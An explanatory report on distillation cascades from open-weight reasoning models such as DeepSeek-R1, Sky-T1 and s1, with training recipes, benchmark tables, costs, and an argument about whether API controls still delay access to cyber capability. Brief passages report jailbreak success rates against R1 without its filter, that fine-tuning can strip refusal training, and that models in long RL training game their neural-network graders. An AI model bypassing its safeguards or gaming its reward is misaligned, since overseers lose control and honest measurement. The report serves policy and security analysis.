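# Distillation cascades from open-weight reasoning models, and what they mean for AI cyber capability

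## What a distillation cascade is, and the argument about cyber capability

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In a distillation cascade, people distill one teacher whose parameters are public, then use the students, or the text the students learned from, to build further models. The practice spread after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 and invited anyone to distill it.

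Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models behind interfaces they control, partly to stop people from using them to break into other people's systems. Cascades matter to computer security because these precautions may not stop anyone if a comparable model's weights are public and passing its skill on to other models costs little.

### Weights, tokens and reasoning traces

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The input and output are made of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "The capital of France is". The model computes a probability for every token in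 its vocabulary, picks one, probably "Paris", and adds it to the text. It then repeats the computation on the longer text to get the full stop.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run on their own hardware and modify, for example by training them further. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. A closed model's weights stay with its developer, and users reach the model through a chat site or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send a prompt and get text back.

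Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, which yields a base model. All later training is called post-training. Much of it is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce example answers, or reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and receives a reward for successful attempts. Post-training also produces reasoning models, which write out a step-by-step reasoning trace before their final answer.

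*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's model, includes part of a reasoning trace from an experimental precursor. Given an equation with nested square roots, the precursor squares both sides, does some of the algebra, stops to write "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and returns to the original equation. Such a trace is more useful for training another model than the answer alone, because it shows the intermediate steps and the model checking them.

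### How a student learns from a teacher

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean wanted to transfer what a large network or an ensemble of networks (the teacher) had learned to a single network small enough to deploy (the student). They noticed that the teacher's probabilities contain more information than its answer alone. For example, a network that labels a picture as a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and those ratios carry information about how the network generalizes. They therefore trained the student to match the probabilities, which they called soft targets.

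On handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it learned from the labels alone and 74 when it was also trained to match the teacher's outputs. The teacher made 67. In another run, the student's training data contained no 3s, but with one bias value corrected, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

Distillation is harder for language models because an answer is a long sequence of tokens rather than one label. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), Kim and Rush simplified the process for machine translation by having the teacher translate the training sentences, then training the student on those translations as if people had written them. Their best student ran ten times faster than the teacher with little loss in quality. DistilBERT, a smaller, distilled version of Google's BERT, spread through business and research after 2019, according to Quanta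 Magazine's *How Distillation Makes AI Models Smaller and Cheaper*. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes sampling reasoning traces from a strong model and fine-tuning a smaller open model on them as now routine.

In this form distillation is plain SFT with a model as the author of the examples. The builder collects questions, has the teacher write a trace and an answer for each, usually throws out the wrong ones, and adjusts the student's weights so that the remaining text becomes more probable. For a question *q* and a teacher's text of *n* tokens, *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the quantity to minimize, which for a single text is

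$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P_S(r_t \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1})$$

Here *P*ₛ is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's previous tokens. The negative logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls toward 0, so each token adds a penalty that is larger the less likely the student rated that token.

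Take the question "Add 17 and 5, then double the result", and suppose that the teacher writes just three tokens: "22", "then", "44". With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, the sum might look like this:

| Teacher's token | Student's probability, before training | Penalty | Student's probability, after training | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| then | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
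| 44 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Sum | | 3.10 | | 0.67 |

About three quarters of the initial penalty comes from "44", so training adjusts that prediction most strongly. Multiplying the probabilities gives the chance that the student would write the teacher's whole text unaided, which rises from 4.5% to about 51%. The student also sees "22" before it predicts "44", which is easier than going straight from the question to the answer. In a real trace, earlier text makes the next prediction easier in the same way at thousands of places.

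Why copying a text should pass on a skill takes a little more explaining. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, start from the real goal, which is to make the student's probabilities for all possible answers *y* match the teacher's. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\sum_{y} P_T(y \mid q)\,[\log P_T(y \mid q) - \log P_S(y \mid q)]$$

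The first logarithm depends only on the teacher, so the builder can drop it when training the student. Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so the builder samples one answer from the teacher and gives it all the weight. This leaves the negative log of the student's probability for that answer, which becomes the SFT formula when written out token by token.

The approximation is crude. In Kim and Rush's German-to-English experiments, the teacher's top-ranked translation accounted for an average of only 1.3% of the total probability. The approximation still worked, and averaging over many sampled answers brings the result closer to the full sum.

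Because the method needs only text, the teacher and student can be quite different models. Yan and colleagues at Alibaba used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to teach a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that has a different tokenizer. After training on 448,000 examples, the student scored 88.5 on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students.

The method has a known weakness, which Yan and colleagues call exposure bias. In training, the student always continues the teacher's text, but in use it continues its own, and an early mistake can lead it into text its training didn't cover. One remedy is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. This requires the teacher's token probabilities, which anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can get.

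### From one student to a cascade

DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT license with the words "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also let people train on its API's outputs and released six smaller models it had already distilled from R1. Yan and colleagues list fourteen open projects that use the same method and typically publish their questions and the teachers' traces along with the student models.

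Separate distillations become a cascade when a teacher's reasoning traces are published. A second group can train a student on the traces without running the teacher. A third group can use that student as a teacher, or filter and extend the data.

Fang and colleagues describe a similar process called sequential distillation, in which one team passes a skill from a large teacher through intermediate models to a small final student, because the gap is too large to cross in one step. They warn that errors can pass from one model to the next. A cascade carries the same risk, although nobody plans it and it branches. Builders can add harder questions, stricter filtering or a round of RL between steps, so a later student need not be weaker than an earlier one.

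Fine-tuning the open model itself is one of three related practices that are easy to mistake for distillation. It changes the released weights and produces a model of the same size that needs the same hardware. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that such changes can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Distillation transfers the open model's skill to another model, which may be far smaller.

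Compression also works on the existing weights. Pruning sets some of them to zero and quantization stores each one with fewer digits, but neither trains a new model on examples. Pruning can be combined with distillation. Kim and Rush pruned a distilled student until it had a thirteenth of the teacher's parameters, with a loss of 0.4 points on BLEU, a standard score for translation quality.

Distilling a closed model against its terms uses the same training method as a cascade, but the teacher's owner objects. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this from authorized distillation, which includes learning from a permissively licensed open model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude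 models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Developers respond by closing accounts and hiding the full reasoning traces. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot changed teachers as OpenAI and Anthropic cut off its access.

When an open-weight teacher runs on private hardware, no provider can cut off access by closing an account, and the full reasoning traces are available. However, a lab that has trained on a closed model's outputs may publish its own weights, and every student later distilled from those weights is then trained indirectly on the closed model's outputs.

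### The four-step argument

API controls are measures a developer can take when users must go through its interface: vetting customers, having the model refuse requests, monitoring use, banning accounts and withholding reasoning traces. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently gives up most of these controls, because copies circulate and run where the developer can't see them.

The cyber lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of cyber capability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI treats it as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same capability becomes available without the safeguards. AISI's estimate was four to seven months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gave the narrower range of his title for Epoch AI, a research group, in October 2026. API controls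 on closed models can at best buy time of this kind. The argument that they have stopped buying any runs as follows:

1. Some open-weight model reaches the level of the best closed models in coding.
2. Anyone may use it as a teacher.
3. Building a capable student from it is cheap.
4. Coding ability carries over to finding and exploiting flaws in software.

From these steps it follows, on this view, that API controls on closed models no longer delay access to strong cyber capability.

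Writers on security tend to assert the conclusion along with some of the steps. Uren (2026) states it most plainly, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. Mythos is a closed Anthropic model whose skill at hacking alarmed governments in April 2026. Uren told policymakers to prepare for "a world where everyone has a Mythos 5.0-level model running locally", and called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that attackers already have open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones, and will avoid closed models where dedicated teams watch for attackers and block them. He wants closed models with frontier cyber skills to be widely available to defenders, with monitoring and abuse detection still in place.

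Different sources support the separate steps. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, judges that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, crossed the threshold Mythos had set, though he expects much milder consequences than many others do. DeepSeek's license grants the permission in step 2 outright. For step 3, people usually cite low training costs. Quanta Magazine, for example, reports that Sky-T1, a reasoning model from Berkeley, cost less than $450 to train. Step 4 is often stated as an expectation. Before anyone had published an independent test of a new Kimi coding model, Uren wrote that he expected its better coding to make it better at some security tasks. The Frontier Model Forum adds that a student model can keep its teacher's coding ability while learning little or nothing of the teacher's safety training.

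An attacker could run the public model directly, but the largest open-weight models need servers. Steps 2 and 3 matter because Uren's picture of such a model on every desk requires something much smaller, which a student can be. The argument holds only if "capable" in step 3 refers to the skill that step 4 relies on. A student that has learned to solve contest mathematics doesn't qualify unless it can also write and repair software nearly as well as its teacher.

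## DeepSeek-R1 and its six distilled models

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, along with six smaller models that it had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning traces. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The smaller models have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. The software developer Simon Willison tried them the same day. In *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B* (2025), he puts the full model at more than 650 GB, far too big for his laptop with 64 GB of memory. A slightly compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter model was an 8.5 GB download and ran without trouble.

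### Training the teacher

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The company first trained this base model with RL alone, to see whether reasoning would develop without examples to copy. The result was R1-Zero, the precursor with the "aha moment".

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on problems whose answers a program could check. A math answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't, and code for contest problems had to pass a set of tests. A second reward went to responses that marked the reasoning and the final answer separately. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to grade answers because a model in long RL training tends to exploit such a grader's mistakes.

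The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt each question 16 times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets this advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, and limits how far each update can move the model. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the format reward is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A single right attempt among 16 would get +3.87. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

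Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer, and the word "wait", nearly absent at first, became frequent after about step 8,000. They were also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four stages:

1. SFT on thousands of R1-Zero's correct traces, which human annotators and DeepSeek-V3, the company's chat model, had helped turn into a readable style.
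2. RL on checkable problems, with an extra reward for sticking to one language.
3. Rejection sampling, in which the model from stage 2 answered a large set of questions several times each and DeepSeek kept only correct answers. DeepSeek added general material such as writing and translation, then fine-tuned V3-Base afresh on the whole collection.
4. A second round of RL, which added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Here DeepSeek did use neural networks as judges, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the model to game them.

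### The 800,000 samples and the six students

DeepSeek also trained the students on the collection from stage 3. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its exact size as 804,745 samples, of which 395,285 are mathematics, 211,129 are code, 177,812 are general tasks, and the rest are science and logic. At an average of 5,355 tokens per sample, the collection contains about 4.3 billion tokens, 92% of them in mathematics and code.

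DeepSeek trained each student on the collection with SFT for two or three epochs. It did not add RL because it wanted to demonstrate distillation by itself, although the first version of *DeepSeek-R1* mentions that adding RL brought significant further gains.

The reasoning traces used to train the distilled models came from the intermediate model at the end of stage 2, and the general samples came largely from V3's data. DeepSeek describes the samples as R1's, although the finished R1 didn't generate them. The company also published scores for its intermediate models, so readers can compare the distilled models with the model that generated their reasoning traces, and with V3-Base after it was trained on the same samples.

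MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition math problems, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and LiveCodeBench is a set of recent programming-contest problems. For these three benchmarks and AIME, the table shows the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, measured over many attempts. Codeforces is a programming-contest site that rates competitors with a system similar to the one used in chess.

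| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, finished | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| R1 after stage 2 (wrote the traces) | 74.0 | 95.9 | 70.7 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| R1 after stage 3 (V3-Base trained on the samples) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
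| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 32B, RL without distillation | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | – |
| OpenAI o1-mini (closed, reasoning) | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 53.8 | 1820 |
| OpenAI GPT-4o (closed, non-reasoning) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

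The 32B student has about a twentieth of its teacher's parameters, yet it came within 1.4 points of the stage 2 model on AIME and matched it on Codeforces. It had the advantage of being trained only on the teacher's successful outputs. On GPQA it trailed by 8.6 points, probably because those questions require more factual knowledge, and a small network can store less of it.

A student's starting model mattered as well as its size. The 70B Llama student did slightly worse than the 32B Qwen student on AIME and Codeforces. The 7B student, which started from an Alibaba model specialized for math, beat the 8B Llama student on both math tests but on neither coding test.

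DeepSeek advertised the 32B and 70B students as on par with o1-mini. They beat o1-mini in mathematics but trailed it on Codeforces by 129 and 187 points, respectively. The smallest student, which can run in a web browser, beat GPT-4o at contest mathematics but solved only about half as many LiveCodeBench problems.

All of these scores are now out of date. Yan and colleagues' much smaller student model has since beaten R1 by almost nine points on the same AIME, though newer training data may include those questions, which date from early 2024. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats R1 as the example of an RL-first design, now one of several families of reasoning models, including one whose reasoning can be turned on and off. Hugging Face's catalog for Dell servers marks *DeepSeek-R1* as deprecated. Developers of the leading open models of 2026, such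 as GLM-5.3, compete on long coding tasks, which DeepSeek hardly trained R1 to do.

### Distillation against direct RL

If RL on checkable problems works so well, a builder might apply it directly to a small model, without a teacher. DeepSeek tried this with Qwen2.5-32B, the base model of its 32B student. The model trained for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems, making 512 attempts per step, or over 5 million in total.

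The RL-trained model scored 47.0 on AIME and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, while the student trained only on about 800,000 finished samples scored 72.6 and 57.2. The RL run seems to have been sound, since its model performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen team. However, the run tested only one RL recipe, from the early days of the method.

Both models started from the same weights, so the difference came from the training. A large model had found good ways of solving problems through RL, and the student could learn them from text without having to discover them. DeepSeek had also tried RL on a 7B model and a 16B model early in the project, but their responses grew longer and more repetitive, and their AIME scores didn't improve meaningfully. One possible reason is that, under GRPO, a weak model learns nothing from the many hard questions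 on which all 16 of its attempts fail, whereas a teacher's trace shows it a complete solution.

The base model still affects performance. V3-Base, trained on the same samples as the students, scored 5.5 points higher than the 32B student on AIME and 9.1 points higher on GPQA.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, looked more closely at what a student gains. They separate accuracy, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, from capability, which is whether the model can solve it at all in a large number of attempts. If the chance per attempt is *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

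$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. On a test set of 500 problems, RL raised the accuracy of a 1.5B model by about 14 percentage points and that of a 3B model by about 9, but did not change their capability. With 256 attempts per problem, the 1.5B model solved 97.2% of the set before RL and 97.0% after.

DeepSeek's 1.5B student improved on both measures. On the 2025 AIME, its base model solved 56.7% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the student solved 70.0%. To find out why, Kim and colleagues trained another student from the same base model, with QwQ-32B as the teacher. They used only questions that the base model could already solve at least occasionally, so that the student would learn a way of reasoning but no new knowledge. This student beat the base model when both had few attempts,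 but its lead disappeared as the number of attempts rose. Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a student can solve only if the teacher's text contains knowledge the student lacked.

That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the experiment. Their student was trained on at most 30,000 samples, while DeepSeek's was trained on about 800,000 from a different teacher, and either difference could explain part of the result. The tests also covered only mathematics and models of up to 3 billion parameters. If the conclusion holds more widely, a builder who wants to teach a student security work needs traces about security work, because general reasoning traces would mostly make the student more reliable at what it can already do.

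The comparison provides evidence both for and against the four-step argument. Later builders who use an open teacher can skip the most demanding part of the work, which supports the claim that capable students are cheap to train. But somebody has to train the teacher first, and DeepSeek expects that going beyond existing levels will still take stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

### Software engineering

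R1's gains over V3, which DeepSeek had built from the same base model, were very uneven:

| Test | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 36.2 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 49.6 | 53.3 |

The last two tests come closest to a programmer's job. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported problems in real software projects, and Aider-Polyglot tests whether it can edit code in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model without R1's kind of reasoning training, scored 50.8 on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above R1.

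DeepSeek says it applied little RL to software engineering because RL requires checking every attempt, and checking a change to a real project takes much longer than checking a contest answer. It promised to do more in the next version. Much of the improvement on Aider-Polyglot came in stage 3, when the score rose from 25.6 to 44.8. DeepSeek attributes this rise to the general and code-engineering samples it added in that stage.

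R1 also couldn't use tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and it was worse than V3 at function calling, in which a model issues commands to other software. The samples lacked tool use too. Some covered debugging and program repair, but nearly all consisted of one question and one answer. An agent that looks for a flaw in a large program has to read files, run tools and react to the results over many turns.

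DeepSeek published no software-engineering scores for the six students. It showed that they had learned to solve contest mathematics and programming problems and answer science questions, so the first generation of the cascade provides little evidence about step 4 of the argument, the move from coding ability to security work.

### Licenses and safeguards

The MIT license lets people use, change and sell a work as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek added that the permission covers "distillation for training other LLMs". OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using the companies' models to develop competing ones.

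DeepSeek's earlier terms were also stricter than R1's MIT license. The OSAI Index, which rates AI models for openness, lists a separate model license for V3-Base. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalog of software licenses, reproduces a DeepSeek model license that restricts certain uses and requires anyone who builds on the model to pass those restrictions on. The MIT license has no such terms, so the models distilled from R1 don't inherit any use restrictions from R1.

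The six distilled models inherit license terms from their base models. Four are built on Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and two on Llama models under Meta's own terms, which Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* (2024) calls a "custom commercial license". DeepSeek nevertheless attached an MIT license to the Llama students, and Willison wondered on release day whether it was allowed to. NVIDIA's developer page for the smaller Llama student, *deepseek-ai / deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, lists both licenses. Developers can avoid the question by starting from a Qwen student.

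People can ignore a license, and the technical safeguards were weak once R1 ran outside DeepSeek's servers. The company tested R1 with more than 2,000 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Without the external filter that DeepSeek recommends, the jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe answers from 25.2% to 85.9%. With the filter, the share was 4.3%, mostly because the filter rejected the requests. Someone who runs R1 privately can leave the filter out. The distilled models also did not go through stage 4 of R1's training, in which DeepSeek rewarded harmlessness.

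### Whether R1 was itself a student

Soon after the release, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models. If so, the cascade started from a closed model, and R1's low cost was partly due to OpenAI's spending.

DeepSeek told the referees reviewing the R1 paper for the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, an article reprinted from *Nature*. In the paper, DeepSeek concedes that the base model, V3-Base, may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denies adding such text on purpose.

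As further evidence, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B. That model came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so its training data could not have contained the OpenAI model's traces. After about 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore bring out reasoning without leaked traces. But 22.3% is far below R1's score, and the experiment can't show what DeepSeek's own training data contained.

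DeepSeek hasn't published that data, so outsiders can't check. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, couldn't be completely sure, but thought other labs' replications showed the recipe was good enough without OpenAI's help. On this evidence, R1's reasoning probably came mostly from its own RL, with an unknown contribution from OpenAI models' output on the web.

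Other groups could download the students, but because the training data was missing, they had to have R1 write fresh traces to train new ones, as the OpenThoughts project did. By September 2025 people had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model, though the count doesn't measure how many new models resulted.

### What the $294,000 paid for

The most quoted figure about R1 is its training cost of $294,000. It comes from a table in the revised paper and assumes that an Nvidia H800 chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours ($202,000), creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000 ($10,000) and R1 itself took 41,000 ($82,000).

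The $294,000 excludes the base model, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American, so a newcomer without a base model could not have made R1 for that sum. The table also has no entries for salaries, preliminary experiments on smaller models, failed approaches or the six distilled models. Even with the base model included, the total is well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models reportedly cost.

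The $10,000 spent on data matters more to a cascade. That is a little over a cent per sample, not counting the cost of having people check some of the text. An outsider could have bought a similar quantity from DeepSeek. At the API's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, 4.3 billion tokens would have cost about $9,400, plus whatever the buyer spent on wrong answers.

DeepSeek doesn't report what it cost to train the students, but it can be roughly estimated. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Two or three passes through the samples with a 32B model would therefore take about 1,200 to 1,800 chip-hours, if each chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second. At $2 an hour, that comes to $2,400 to $3,600, though the real figure was probably higher because long texts take extra computation. Given a finished teacher and a free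 base model, a student that rivaled o1-mini in mathematics thus cost upwards of $12,000, probably mostly for the traces. Sky-T1 and s1 soon cut the cost of a reasoning model much further by using far fewer traces.

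## Sky-T1 and s1: what a few hundred dollars paid for

NovaSky, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, released Sky-T1 in January 2025. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington followed with s1 about three weeks later. Both groups fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight Alibaba model without reasoning training. NovaSky used about 17,000 reasoning traces and the s1 group used 1,000, whereas DeepSeek had used some 800,000 samples to train the models it distilled from R1. The final training run cost about $450 for Sky-T1 and $20 for s1.

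Neither Sky-T1 nor the original s1 was distilled from R1, though people often describe both that way. Sky-T1 learned from QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's open-weight reasoning model. NovaSky's suggested citation for its announcement is dated January 9, 2025, eleven days before R1 came out. s1 learned from a closed model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental. The s1 group later trained another version, s1.1, on traces from R1.

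### Sky-T1

The recipe in NovaSky's *Sky-T1* has four steps:

1. NovaSky collected mathematics problems from NuminaMath, a public set that includes contest problems, and programming problems from two other public sets, APPS and TACO. It added 1,000 science and puzzle examples from STILL-2, an earlier open reasoning project.
2. QwQ wrote out solutions, and GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, rewrote them in a uniform format.
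3. NovaSky threw out wrong solutions, comparing mathematical answers with the reference answers and running programs against tests. This left about 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 coding examples.
4. It fine-tuned the Qwen model on the result for three epochs, which took 19 hours on eight H100s, Nvidia graphics cards for data centers.

The rewriting also raised the share of QwQ's APPS solutions that counted as correct from about 25% to more than 90%. The share had been low because NovaSky had to assume that the finished program was in the last block of code, and QwQ sometimes put it in the middle. Because a closed model did the rewriting, Sky-T1 depended partly on that model even though its teacher, QwQ, was open.

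NovaSky's scores, in percent:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench easy | LiveCodeBench medium | LiveCodeBench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (base model) | 16.7 | 76.2 | 45.5 | 84.6 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Sky-T1 | 43.3 | 82.4 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 56.8 | 17.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (teacher) | 50.0 | 85.4 | 52.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 17.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview (closed) | 40.0 | 81.4 | 75.2 | 92.9 | 54.9 | 16.3 |

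Sky-T1 solved 13 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, compared with 5 for its base model and 15 for its teacher, QwQ. It roughly matched QwQ on medium and hard coding problems, although both failed more than 80% of the hard ones. On GPQA, which depends more on factual knowledge, Sky-T1 trailed o1-preview by 18 points.

The $450 bought a model that followed instructions better than QwQ, but not a stronger or smaller one, since QwQ was the same size as Sky-T1 and already free to download. A follow-up paper, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025), measured how well models follow instructions. QwQ scored 42.5%, the base model 78.7%, and a student trained on 17,000 of QwQ's traces 75.8%.

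The recipe was probably more useful than the model. NovaSky published its data, code and weights, and a company called Bespoke Labs soon used a similar method to prepare and release 17,000 traces from a different teacher, R1. Within weeks, Li and colleagues, who belong to the group behind the original recipe, had trained another student on those traces. The confusion about Sky-T1's teacher may come from their paper, which is presented as the academic account of Sky-T1 but takes its main results from the student trained on R1 traces.

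### s1

Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, wanted the simplest method that would produce a strong reasoning model. They gathered about 59,000 questions from 16 sources and had Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. Then they filtered the collection in three steps:

1. For quality, they removed failed responses and badly formatted text.
2. For difficulty, they had two Qwen models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempt every question and removed any that either model solved. About 24,500 questions remained.
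3. For diversity, they sorted the questions by subject, repeatedly picked a subject at random, and drew a question from it with a preference for long traces. They stopped at 1,000.

s1 did not require the solutions chosen for its training set to be correct, and only a little over half were. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

s1 was possible because Gemini displayed its reasoning at the time, as Gizmodo's *New AI Reasoning Model Rivaling OpenAI Trained on Less Than $50* pointed out. Google's terms prohibited using Gemini's API to develop competing models, according to Windows Central. But once Muennighoff and colleagues published the 1,000 traces, other developers could train on them without a Google account.

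The group trained s1.1 on the same 1,000 questions, but with reasoning traces from R1 instead of Gemini. The table gives the main scores in percent. "Budget forcing" controls how long the model reasons.

| Model | Training examples | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (base model) | – | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1 without budget forcing | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
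| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| s1.1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| R1's 32B student | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o1-preview (closed) | – | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI o1 (closed) | – | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

Some press coverage went well beyond these numbers. Digital Trends' *Turns out, it's not that hard to do what OpenAI does* said that s1 performed as well as o1 and R1. On AIME, s1 solved 17 problems, while o1 and R1 solved the equivalent of 22 and 24. In mathematics, s1 did beat o1-preview, OpenAI's earlier and weaker release.

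Small differences in AIME scores mean little. NovaSky measured the base model at 16.7, while Muennighoff and colleagues measured the same weights at 26.7. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) averaged several runs and got 13.3. The highest and lowest of these results differ by as much as s1's lead over Sky-T1.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether the filtering helped by training the same base model on other selections from their pool. The model scored 36.7% on AIME when trained on 1,000 random examples and 26.7% when trained on 1,000 chosen for diversity alone, compared with 50.0% for the full three-step selection. Training on all 59,000 examples raised the score to 53.3%, a difference of one problem, but took 394 H100 hours instead of 7.

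The evidence for careful selection comes mostly from those AIME scores, where the carefully selected set beat the random set by four problems. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.3 to 26.7 points. On MATH-500, which has 500 problems, the models trained on each selection all scored between 90 and 93, so a builder who picked 1,000 traces at random would still have got most of the improvement on that test.

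### What budget forcing added

Budget forcing controls how long the model reasons while answering, without changing its weights. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait", so the model keeps reasoning and sometimes catches a mistake.

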